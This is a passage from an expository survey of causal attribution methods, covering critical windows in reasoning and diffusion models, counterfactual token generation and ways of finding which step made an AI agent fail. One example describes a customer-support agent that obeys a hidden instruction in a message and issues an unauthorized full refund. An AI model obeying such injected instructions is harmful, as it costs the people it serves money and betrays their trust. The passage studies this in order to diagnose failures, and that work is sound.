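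They then tested three models on seven sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. For 400 questions from each set, they cut the model's answer at a series of points and generated 100 continuations from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On the MATH benchmark, 42.2% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B had a critical window, compared with 30.2% for Phi-3 and 16.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

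Answers with a window were less accurate for every model on every set of questions. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points, for Qwen on a set of algebra problems, to 73, for Llama on easy science questions. (The text of the paper describes the largest gap as "73% lower accuracy", but its table gives differences between accuracy rates.)

The windows do not necessarily cause the errors. A problem that the model always solves has no window, so answers with windows come disproportionately from problems on which the model is unsure, which it also tends to get wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would remove this difference between problems.

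A simple model in the same paper may explain why a window need not grow with the length of the text. The solver is in either a strong or a weak mode, and each step makes progress with probability 0.5 + Δ in the strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in the weak one. Telling from the text which mode produced it takes on the order of 1/Δ² steps, however long the whole solution is.

### When the first noise determines the image

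A deterministic sampler adds no randomness after drawing the starting array. In the two-group example, let y be the array's position along the line through the two means, measured from the midpoint. With γ = 0, each step changes y by h · r · tanh(ry), which always has the same sign as y. A run that starts slightly to one side of the midpoint therefore ends in the group on that side. Beyler and Bach illustrate this with a similar two-group example. With the random sampler, however, trajectories through the same point can end in either group until the window.

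It is then unclear what it means for step t to decide a feature. One natural test is to resume a recorded run from that step. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) stored the array at each step of a run that produced a horse, generated many images from each stored array, and counted how many a classifier labeled as horses. With their random sampler, this fraction rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500 of the countdown. The fraction is the value of a history, with "is a horse" as the outcome. With a deterministic sampler, every continuation would be identical, so the fraction would be 0 or 1 from the first step, and by this test the random draw of the starting array would decide every feature.

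Renoising still works, as Li and Chen point out, because it adds fresh noise even if the sampler uses none. In the two-group example, the image changes group whenever the noise pushes it past the midpoint. At t = ln R this happens 16% of the time, compared with 22% for the random sampler. The test still shows how much noise erases the feature, and so at which noise levels the arrays contain enough information to identify it, but it no longer describes an event in the original run. So a feature can have a clear critical window even though its presence was certain before the first step.

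Li and Chen expect renoising to erase a feature at lower noise levels than resuming from the stored array does, because the added noise may itself change the feature. For a random sampler with γ = √2, this difference should disappear on average. Beyler and Bach note that such a sampler reproduces the whole noising process in reverse, not just the distribution at each noise level. Given the finished image, the stored array then has exactly the same distribution as a renoised one, so the feature survives both tests at the same average rate over many runs. The results can still differ for a single image or when the network is inexact.

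An experimenter could also take the stored array from a deterministic run and continue the run from there with a random sampler. This would measure how far the array determines the feature, but under a different policy from the one that made the image.

The remaining option is to ask which edits at step t can still change the feature. This question applies to any sampler, but the answer depends on the edit. If a deterministic run starts near the midpoint, a tiny push at the start can change the group, while the same push near the end does not change it.

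### Editing the network at chosen steps

Tests on real image generators show that an image can still change after the starting noise is fixed. Using the deterministic DDIM sampler, Tinaz and colleagues could roughly predict an image's layout at the first of 50 steps. At that step, their predicted object outlines overlapped the final ones with a score of about 0.26, where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match. The predictions improved little after about the middle of the run.

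To test whether the layout was also fixed, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and looked for features that correspond to objects. They then tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the image by strengthening its features there and weakening them everywhere else. This worked early in the run. The layout could therefore still be changed, even though it was predictable at the first step if nobody intervened.

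In the middle part of the run, the same edits distorted the image without moving the main objects. In one case, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book, while the large book elsewhere stayed where it was. Features for a cartoon, beach or painted look had different effects. Early in the run, they changed the composition but didn't produce the style. In the middle, they produced the style without changing the composition, and near the end they altered only fine texture.

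An edit can also fail because information reaches the output by another route. Tinaz and colleagues needed strong edits even at the start, and they suspect that connections bypassing the edited layer carried the original layout forward. So a failed late edit is weaker evidence than a successful early one.

#### Suppressing a cat early or late

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], which makes an image in four steps. Much of its network processes the prompt and the image in two separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers replaced parts of the network with transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. This let the researchers trace how earlier features contribute to a later one and draw the result as a graph.

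In graphs for 20 features of the image stream at each of the four steps, the prompt's stream supplied an average of 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and only 5.4% at the last. The prompt's share also fell in two other models, though in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it was still about 36% at the end.

If these graphs reflect causes, editing the prompt's features should change the image when done early in sampling, but not when done late. To test this, Mazur and colleagues suppressed the features for "cat" in the prompt's stream in either the first two steps or the last two. They used 12 prompts with three random seeds each, and annotators compared the images without knowing which edit had produced them. Early suppression removed the cat from 26 of the 36 images, and late suppression removed it from none.

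The difference is large, but 36 images are too few to rule out a small late effect. The late result shows that the prompt's features had lost their influence. Removing the cat might still have been possible by editing the image stream, which presumably carried the cat by then and which this comparison left unedited. The edit also multiplied each feature's activation by −30, far outside the normal range. Strength alone doesn't explain the cat's removal, because late edits of the same strength left it in place, but an edit this extreme may damage a noisy image more than a nearly finished one.

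The same early edit removed the watercolor style from a picture of a cat, while the late edit left the picture unchanged. In the 50-step model, edits in the middle of the run changed the style. These results need not conflict, because a test that divides four steps into two halves cannot separate the early and middle stages.

#### What one graph explains

Each graph explains how strongly earlier features drive one feature at one step and one place in the network. It doesn't explain the finished image. For features of the image stream, the earlier features in a simplified graph account for 46% of the quantity to be explained, while transcoder errors and features left out of the graph account for another 30%. The method holds the attention pattern fixed, so it shows which information attention moved but not why attention moved that information.

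Mazur and colleagues tested whether a graph picks out useful causes on prompts such as "a white stop sign on the road", for which the model often makes the sign red. Suppressing one red feature of the image stream raised the share of images with the requested color from 36.2% to 56.2%. Suppressing three more features chosen from that feature's graph raised it to 82.1%. When the three were instead chosen by how often they were active together with the red feature, the share was 76.7%, which isn't significantly lower, but the object was ruined in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8% when they were chosen from the graph.

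Another experiment shows why testing one feature at a time can mislead. On prompts that asked for a dog, suppressing the dog features produced a cat in only one of 36 images. Inverting a feature that normally suppresses cat features never produced one. Combining the two edits produced a cat in 36.1% of images, even though the edits were weaker. This resembles the interactions between attention heads in the second section, but the edit strengths differed between conditions, so the experiment doesn't measure the size of the interaction. The color and dog edits also applied at every step, so they show which features matter but not when.

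#### Features that mark a change

Neighboring steps have similar activations, so a feature that is active at one step tends to stay active at the next. This makes it hard to see when its content first appeared. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, therefore subtracted the part of each activation that they could predict linearly from the one before:

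rᵢ = aᵢ − (Waᵢ₋₁ + b)

Here a is the activation at one of six recorded steps, and W and b are fitted by regression. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the first activation together with the five remainders, so each of its features covers the whole run but tends to concentrate on the transition where something new appears.

One test of the method changed the prompt partway through a run, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% by chance. An autoencoder trained on the raw activations did no better than chance, because it assigned nearly every switch to the first transition.

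The researchers knew when the new information arrived here because they had supplied it. In an ordinary run with a deterministic sampler, no new information arrives after the start. A feature that appears at step 20 marks the point where the network's representation changes in a way a linear rule can't predict. Yeung and colleagues don't establish what causal role the features play.

### Tracing a step back to the training images

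The causes of an image also include the pictures in the training data. An experimenter could remove a picture, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every picture would take far too much computation. Attribution methods instead estimate the result using gradients, which describe how each training picture changed the model's weights.

In 2023, Georgiev and colleagues scored the influence of training pictures separately for each denoising step. In the run that ended in a horse, the pictures with the most positive influence began to show horses around step 575, as the horse was emerging. After about step 500, the pictures with the most negative influence showed horses too, probably because once the image is sure to contain a horse, pictures of other horses mainly pull it toward a different horse. The same training picture can therefore help at an early step and hurt at a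 later one, and a single total across steps could hide both effects.

These scores hold the array at the given step fixed. If the picture had not been in the training data, the earlier steps would also have gone differently, so the scores leave out any influence the picture had through the array. Nguyen's rule that an attribution should state what it holds fixed applies here too.

Xie, Li and colleagues found in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) that the time step can distort such scores. They gave each training picture one score for the whole generated image, calculated by multiplying the gradients of the two. But training draws a random time step each time it uses a picture, and in their model the gradients were much larger at noisy steps. So training pictures that happened to be paired with noisy steps seemed to influence almost every generated image.

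To measure this, Xie and colleagues took 500 training pictures with almost no estimated influence on a given image. For each picture, they changed only the time step used in training, replacing it with the one that gave the largest gradient. The pictures rose by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000. They then rescaled the gradients so that their size no longer dominated the scores. They also note that D-TRAK, another follow-up, got better results by changing Georgiev and colleagues' underlying method in ways that had no theoretical justification. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that the theory behind a method is right.

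### Language models that denoise text

Some language models also generate text by denoising instead of writing from left to right. Masked diffusion uses blanks as noise, and the model fills them in over several rounds, in any order. Uniform diffusion replaces real tokens with random ones, and Gaussian diffusion adds noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. Uniform and Gaussian models can revise a token many times before they finish, while a masked model normally keeps each token it fills in.

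This makes decisions in a masked model very abrupt. If a model can produce only two texts, equally likely, which differ in 100 places, then a token at any one of those places determines the other 99. Blanking out part of a finished text and filling it in again can therefore change it into the other text only if the blanks cover all 100 places. With 99% of the text blank, the chance of a change is about 18%, and with 95% blank it is 0.3%. Li and colleagues' formula for this case puts the window for a 10% error between 95.5% and 99.9% blank.

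*Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares the three types on a larger artificial family, in which the possible texts are a huge number of random strings of zeros and ones. As the string length d grows, the window's share of the range of noise levels shrinks in proportion to 1/d for masked diffusion but only to 1/√d for the other two.

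The window is narrow because each revealed digit rules out about half of the strings that still fit. With 1,000 positions and e²⁰⁰ possible strings, only one is left around the 289th digit. Ten digits earlier, about a thousand strings still fit, and ten digits later, the chance that any wrong one fits is about one in a thousand. The whole change takes about 20 digits and would still take about 20 if the strings were ten times as long. In the other two types, every digit is visible but unreliable, and the amount of information in the noisy string varies by chance in proportion to √d, which spreads the transition out.

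Chen and Wang use this to prove that, on these strings, masked diffusion can need many more runs of the network than the other types, because the sampler has to find the window first. Someone looking for the step that decided a text would face a similar problem. In the example with 1,000 digits, a renoising test at every fiftieth digit could miss the window and show only that the text was undecided at one test point and decided at the next. Real text is far less random than these strings, so the exact rates may not apply to it.

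## Fresh or repeated randomness: counterfactuals about one run

Resampling a sentence and renoising an image both continue a run with new random draws, so they show what would happen on average if a step were different. Someone investigating a single failure may instead want to know what would have happened in that run with the same random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that gives its favorite color as blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If an experimenter changes "blue" to "purple" and samples the rest again, the model may then thank the user for asking. If the experimenter also repeats the original random draws, the sentence keeps its form and becomes "It is the color of lavender."

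### Abduction, action and prediction

Judea Pearl's standard method for questions about a single case has three steps:

1. Abduction: work out from the record what the random draws were, or could have been.
2. Action: set the variable in question to its new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that follows, using the draws from step 1.

Suppose the coding agent saw an error, skipped the tests and failed. Would it have succeeded if there had been no error and it had still skipped the tests? In the structural model of the first section, the task succeeds when a random number between 0 and 1 is below the listed probability, which was 0.2 in this run. The run failed, so its number was above 0.2. Without the error, the threshold would be 0.8. Numbers between 0.2 and 0.8 make up three-quarters of the range that is still possible, so the chance of success is 0.75. A new run with no error and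 skipped tests would have a slightly higher chance, 0.8, because its number could also be below 0.2.

### Would the agent still have skipped the tests?

That calculation relied on an assumption about the agent's second decision. In new runs without an error, the agent skips the tests 80% of the time. To say what it would have done in this run, an investigator needs a model of how random draws determine its choices.

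The usual one is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed for reviewing medical treatment decisions. It gives every option i a score and picks the option with the highest:

scoreᵢ = log pᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, and each uᵢ is a separate random number between 0 and 1. This procedure picks option i with probability exactly pᵢ. In a counterfactual, the probabilities change and the g's stay the same.

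After an error, the agent runs the tests with probability 0.8 and skips them with probability 0.2, so the log-probability of testing is higher by log 0.8 − log 0.2 = 1.39. The agent skipped the tests in this run, so the g for skipping must have exceeded the g for testing by more than 1.39. Without the error, the agent tests with probability 0.2 and skips with probability 0.8. Skipping then has both the higher log-probability and the larger g, so under this model the agent would certainly have skipped the tests.

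Oberst and Sontag call the underlying property counterfactual stability. The result can change from i to j only if j's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than i's. Here the probability of skipping has quadrupled and the probability of testing has fallen to a quarter of its earlier value, so a switch from skipping to testing is impossible.

#### Three mechanisms with the same probabilities

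Other sampling mechanisms produce the same behavior but give a different counterfactual answer. For example, a sampler could order the options from most to least likely, lay their probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, and pick the option where a single random number falls. After an error, testing covers 0 to 0.8 and skipping covers the rest, so an agent that skipped must have drawn a number above 0.8. Without the error, skipping comes first and covers 0 to 0.8, so the same number would select testing.

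| How the draws lead to a choice | Chance that this run would have skipped the tests without the error |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1 |
| a separate draw for each situation | 0.8 |
| one number, options sorted by probability | 0 |

With all three, the agent tests after 80% of errors and in 20% of runs without an error. As with the path effect in the second section, no experiment that sets the message can distinguish the three, because each run shows the response to only one message.

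A language model's sampler is a program, so someone who has saved its random state could rerun the model with the other message and see what that installation would have written. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a version of Gumbel-max. Replacing it with the sorting sampler could reverse the answer without changing any probability, so the rerun reveals little about why the agent skipped the tests. A customer or a live web page has no such program to rerun.

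The choice of mechanism doesn't affect averages. Oberst and Sontag prove that averaging the counterfactuals of all observed runs gives the ordinary effect of the intervention. With Gumbel-max, none of the runs that skipped the tests after an error would have tested without the error, while a quarter of those that tested would still have done so. The average rate of testing without the error is therefore 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is correct.

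#### How much stability assumes

Oberst and Sontag defend stability with an example that has four possible results. An action changes their probabilities from 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and the second result was observed without the action. If the intervals lie in numerical order on the line, the counterfactual result is the third, even though the action makes the third less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. Swapping the last two intervals changes the counterfactual result to the fourth. Gumbel-max rules out the third result and gives a 77% chance that the second would still have occurred.

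Stability is intuitive, but it is still an assumption. For a choice between two options, it gives the smallest chance of a different result that the probabilities allow. In the failed run, the 0.75 chance of success without the error is the lowest value compatible with the table, and other mechanisms could raise it to 1. So when the only outcomes are success and failure, assuming stability gives the highest chance the probabilities allow that a failure would have happened anyway. With more than two possible results, Gumbel-max does not always give the smallest chance of a different result. In the four-result example, another mechanism could have kept the second result with certainty. Chatzi and colleagues also cite work showing that stability sometimes permits the kind of result it was meant to exclude.

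The cautious alternative is to report the whole range. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) computes bounds that cover every causal model compatible with the known probabilities, and notes that without further assumptions they are often as wide as 0 to 1, as for the skipped tests. Loose bounds become looser over many steps. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the bounds to probabilities estimated from limited data. They narrow the range by assuming stability and a second condition, under which observing a result cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual. Their bounds hold for every compatible model that meets both conditions, but the data cannot test those conditions.

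Counterfactuals about single runs can still be useful for finding mistakes. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, Oberst and Sontag trained a policy on records that omitted patients' glucose levels and diabetes. By standard estimates from the records, the policy was better than the simulated doctors, but it was much worse. The average over counterfactual trajectories was just as wrong. However, about 10% of the patients died but would have lived under the new policy, according to the model, and a reviewer could check those cases against the full charts. In one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

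### Repeating a language model's draws

The random draws behind a text can be recorded during generation or inferred afterward. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory because the program can regenerate the draws from it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) infers possible draws from a finished text. For each position, the method draws a score for the token that appears there, then draws scores for all other tokens from the distribution restricted to values below that score. Many sets of draws could have produced the same text, so this gives a range of counterfactual texts. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) gives the general rule that a unique answer requires either records kept during generation or a mechanism that can be run backward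 from the result to the noise.

Restarting a run halfway through a text with the same seed does not repeat the original randomness. The seed fixes where the stream of random numbers starts, so the restarted run would use the first numbers of the stream where the original used later ones.

Repeating the draws doesn't guarantee a similar text either. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name in the first sentence to Maeve. With fresh draws, the story diverged after a few words. With repeated draws, the next sentence stayed the same, but the endings differed. Lyra ends up alone and full of regret, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love. A small change in the probabilities eventually changes one token, and every later token then has a different context. The method also assigns each draw to a position in the text, so adding one word pairs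 each later draw with a different point in the sentence.

Ravfogel and colleagues reused the same random draws to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. An unedited model would reproduce each text exactly with those draws, so every difference comes from the edit. The texts changed by roughly 10–15%. Among 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome.

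Token-level counterfactuals can be misleading for agents, because the same token can stand for different actions in different scenes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. If the agent chose 2 in the first scene, a token-level counterfactual makes 2 more likely in the second, although the first choice was cautious and the second would be reckless. The paper's method instead classifies each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, carries that class over to the new scene, and picks an action that fits it. The answer then depends on the classification, which someone has to choose.

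### Common random numbers

Repeated draws have another use that doesn't require the right mechanism. An experimenter who wants an average effect can give both settings the same random numbers, so that less of the difference between them is due to luck:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If the two runs tend to succeed and fail together, their results have positive covariance, which makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

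Estimating the effect of reading the documentation with a standard error of a quarter of the effect's size took about 300 runs per setting. About 90 pairs are enough if the two runs in each pair, one with reading and one without, share random numbers for the message, the testing decision and the outcome. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found similar reductions when they compared language models. On college computer science questions, repeating the draws reduced the number of answers needed by 40% for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and by up to 75% for more similar models. For very different models, it barely reduced the number.

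Shah considers common random numbers the way to isolate a step's direct effect in agent runs, but notes that they are hard to use once the two contexts diverge. The number of runs falls from 300 to 90 only because the toy agent makes one random draw per decision. A real agent samples many tokens per decision, and after the first token that differs, the draws in the two runs no longer correspond.

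Sharing draws is safe only for averages, because other results can depend on whether the draws are shared. The share of runs in which reading the documentation changes the result is 15% with shared draws and 46% with separate ones, while the average effect is 0.152 in both cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found the same problem when a judge picked the better of two models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B tied for first place with a compressed version of itself when the draws were separate, but ranked first alone when they were shared.

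### Restoring an agent halfway through a run

All these methods assume that the experimenter can return to the step in question. For an agent, that means restoring the files, the running programs and any random numbers that the environment uses. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested whether a saved state that looks identical also behaves identically.

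One study took snapshots of a tool-use benchmark in 24 states and used hashes, short fingerprints that change if any of the saved data changes, to check the restored copies. A fixed script chose every action, so no language model was involved, but each tool call failed at random with a probability of 5% or 20%. The five copies restored from each snapshot behaved identically to one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

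The environment drew its failures from a stream of random numbers. The snapshot did not record the run's position in that stream, so the copies all resumed from the same wrong position. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

Unrelated random numbers would have produced differences in about 45% and 84% of the states, close to the observed 38% and 83%. The copies therefore matched the live run little better than new runs from the same state would have. They were also poorly suited to averaging, because five copies with the same draws provide only one sample of tool failures.

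#### Exact and distributional replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish exact replay from distributional replay. Replay is exact if a restored run continues identically to the original when the actions follow a fixed rule and the environment's random draws are repeated. It is distributional if, with new draws, continuations from the restored state have the same distribution as continuations from the original state. A claim about what would have happened in one run needs exact replay, but distributional replay is sufficient for measuring an average effect if there are enough repeated runs.

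Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference, and fix the required rate in advance. The reference has to be a separate execution with an unedited history, because restored copies can agree with one another and still be wrong. It can be the live run or a state rebuilt by repeating all the recorded actions, a method that also matched in all 24 states. For distributional replay, the certificate compares repeated continuations on a stated measure, within a margin also fixed in advance. Shah's tool computes how often a replayed model repeats its recorded action, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp report finding no measured figure in Shah's paper or any other agent study they examined.

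The experiment does not show that these replay errors change conclusions about real agents. The script retried each failed call until it worked, so every run got the same final grade, and checking only final grades would have missed the problem. A certificate covers only what the test actions touch, so other parts of the state could still be wrong.

A second environment, AppWorld, failed in a less predictable way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back, but the program kept using the versions in memory and raised no error. They noticed the failure only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. A hash of the commands used to rebuild a state would not have caught it, since the same commands can lead to different states.

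#### Editing the history but not the world

Even with a perfect restoration, an edit may measure a different effect from the one the experimenter intended. Suppose the coding agent hits an error, and the experimenter deletes the error message from its history to find out what the error did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that this measures a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of what the agent sees while the state of the world is held fixed. If the original mistake also damaged the files, the edited run combines a clean history with damaged files, which would not occur in ordinary use.

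In the example, the two effects have opposite signs. Deleting the message but leaving the fault lowers the success rate from 0.44 to 0.26, as in the second section, while preventing the fault raises it to 0.82. Someone who made only the first comparison might conclude that the error had helped. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has to restart before the error occurs or repair both the history and the files.

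The state of the files can greatly affect how well an agent performs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one project. The agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters reset the code to a correct version before each one, but 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier changes.

### Models that do not repeat themselves

Exact replay also requires the model to produce the same output from the same input and the same random draws. Hosted models often don't, because rounding depends on the order of additions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the variation to how servers batch requests. A graphics chip splits long sums into parts that it adds in parallel, and the number of requests in the batch affects how it splits them. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 when added from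 left to right, but 1.01 when the two small numbers are added first. Such a difference can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, so the noise in a structural model of the run has to include other users' requests.

Servers can avoid this by always adding in the same order, but Zhao and colleagues report that this reduces tokens served per second by up to 74%. In *LLM-42* (2026), throughput for the whole batch fell by 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output. The paper suggests that this slowdown is why operators mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification.

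CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, instead processes each prompt alone and pads every later batch to the same size. It also ties the random number stream to the request rather than to a position in the batch, because a request that changed position would otherwise receive different draws, much as the restored snapshots did. In their tests, CoRun gave identical outputs and had 15–324% higher throughput than the fixed-order method. Its guarantee doesn't extend to different hardware, software versions or number formats, so an investigator replaying a run a year later would need to have kept the whole installation.

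Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried replay with a hosted model by resending three requests with the same seed. None of the four completions they could compare matched the original, while a server they controlled reproduced 34 of 34. The sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But an investigator who can't control the server will usually have to use distributional replay. They can rarely infer the draws either, because Ravfogel and colleagues' method needs the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary.

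### Tools that cannot be run twice

A tool that sends an email or charges a credit card can't safely run again for each continuation. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and uses imitations that give repeatable results. An investigator could instead feed the agent the results recorded in the original run, but they apply only while the agent makes the same calls. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran customer-service episodes with the hosted model, 52 of its 56 calls had already diverged from the original run, leaving about one comparable call per episode.

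After that point, a person or a model has to make up the customer's replies. A simulated customer can show how such conversations tend to go, subject to errors in the fitted model. What the actual customer would have written that day depends on circumstances nobody recorded, so the investigator can answer that question only by assuming a mechanism, as with the skipped tests.

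## Finding the step that made an agent fail

After an agent fails, its developer usually has a full record of the run and wants to know which step to fix. Most research on this question looks for the decisive step, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe as the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the task and this definition in 2025 with the Who&When benchmark.

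Which step is decisive depends on what counts as a correction and on what the agent does afterward. Suppose the two-decision agent skipped the documentation, saw an error, skipped the tests and failed. Correcting either decision could have made the run succeed. Skipping the documentation came first, so it is the decisive step, but a developer who examined only that step would miss that the agent later ignored an error message.

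### Several steps can fit the definition

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step would make the run succeed. Choosing the earlier step as the cause is a convention. It suits a developer who wants the agent to read policies, but not one who plans to add a check on refund amounts.

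A strong enough correction can also make a run succeed when it replaces a step where nothing went wrong. If an agent's first action is replaced with one that gives it the full solution, the run succeeds, so the first step would count as decisive in every failure. *DeFA* (2026), which has a language model reason about corrections without carrying them out, therefore considers whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point in the run. When several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each one explains the failure. In one example, an agent finds a table of film rankings (step 12), a second agent uses it to compare two rankings (step 16), and the system reports a count based on that comparison (step 19). DeFA attributes the failure to step 16, although the chain begins at step 12.

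An agent often decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Blocking the refund call would have prevented the loss, but the agent had already decided to issue the refund by then.

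The step that caused an omission is harder to identify, because an agent that never sends a required email could have sent it at any time before it stopped. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels such failures at the point where the agent gives up. In one set of airline tasks, this point came on average 87% of the way through the run. GPT-4o looked for an earlier root cause and did worse than a rule that always names the last step. When the experimenters explained the labeling convention to another model, its average answer moved from 28% to 73% of the way through the run. Its accuracy roughly doubled, though the last-step rule still did better. Some of the models' errors therefore come from using a different definition of the step that caused the failure.

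### Attributing failures by reading transcripts

The usual approach is to give a language model the transcript of a failed run and ask it to name the decisive step. On Who&When, the best method in the original study was right only 14.2% of the time. *FALAT* (2026) guides the model's search by tracing which steps depend on which. By June 2026, it had reached 46.0% on runs from automatically generated agent systems and 29.1% on runs from hand-built ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 38.8% and 18.9% without that guidance.

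Who&When is small. *CatchBench* (2026) counts 126 runs of the first type and 58 of the second. Its labels also depend on people's judgment of which step was decisive, so a model gets no credit for naming a different but equally valid step.

*Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, avoids this judgment by creating the failures. Its designers replay a successful run up to a chosen step, plant an error there and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only runs that then fail. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs, based on 26 existing benchmarks, each labeled with its planted step.

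A planted error that turns success into failure is better evidence of a cause than an annotator's opinion. But if the agent fails 10% of the time when restarted without a planted error, 10% of harmless changes will also appear to cause a failure. Labeling the planted error as the decisive step also doesn't rule out other decisive steps, since the agent could have noticed and repaired the error later.

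#### Planted errors are easy to recognize

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a more serious problem, which is that the planted errors in *Who&When Pro* can often be identified from their wording alone. *Who&When Pro* plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at the chosen step. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another system. In the terms used for reasoning traces, the planted errors are off-policy.

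In ALFAgent, the layout also gives away the position of the error, because the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted step in 310 of the 311 runs. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is therefore almost always correct. Language models not trained on these labels did not exploit this. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were right in 56–59% of the runs, and adding task-related reasoning after the error lowered scores by at most 9 points for the two models that Xu and Gao tested this way. Small models fine-tuned on the labels had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. They scored 99.7–100%, but the same addition lowered their scores by 31–99 points.

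A classifier that reads one step at a time does much worse on errors that agents make on their own than on planted ones. Xu and Gao compared the two kinds of error in their AFTraj benchmark. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The rise from 14.2% on Who&When to almost 60% on ALFAgent is therefore a poor measure of progress, since those two benchmarks contain different kinds of error.

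### Redrawing a step from the same agent

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* tests each step of an agent's run in turn. It keeps all the steps before step k, resamples step k from the same policy, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run.

The results don't directly measure each step's importance, because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the two-decision agent begins its failed run with a greeting that has no effect on the task. The greeting would appear to matter more than the testing decision, because redrawing the greeting gives a success rate of 0.668, the agent's ordinary rate, while redrawing the testing decision gives only 0.44. That rate is lower because the agent has already skipped the documentation and met an error.

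Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing any later step has no detectable chance of turning the failure into a success. For the two-decision agent, the rule selects the decision to skip the tests. For the support agent, it selects the decision to refund, if the agent almost always issues the refund after deciding to.

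This rule is nearly the opposite of the Who&When definition, which picks the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. A developer who ran both methods on the same failure could get different steps, and both could be correct under their own definitions.

#### Comparing the redraw with the original action

The rule can also fail when the environment is random. After an error, the two-decision agent succeeds in 20% of runs even if it skips the tests. Suppose it writes a closing message before the outcome is known. The original run failed, but runs with a redrawn message would succeed 20% of the time, so the rule would select the closing message.

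Comparing each redraw with new continuations that keep the agent's original action removes the distortion from redrawing later steps, because both sets of runs then include the same chance of later recovery. By this measure, redrawing the greeting or the closing message has no effect. Redrawing the decision to skip the documentation raises the success rate by 0.668 − 0.592 = 0.076, and redrawing the decision to skip the tests raises it by 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24. These are the advantages of the original actions with the sign reversed. This comparison doesn't need a rule about the latest step.

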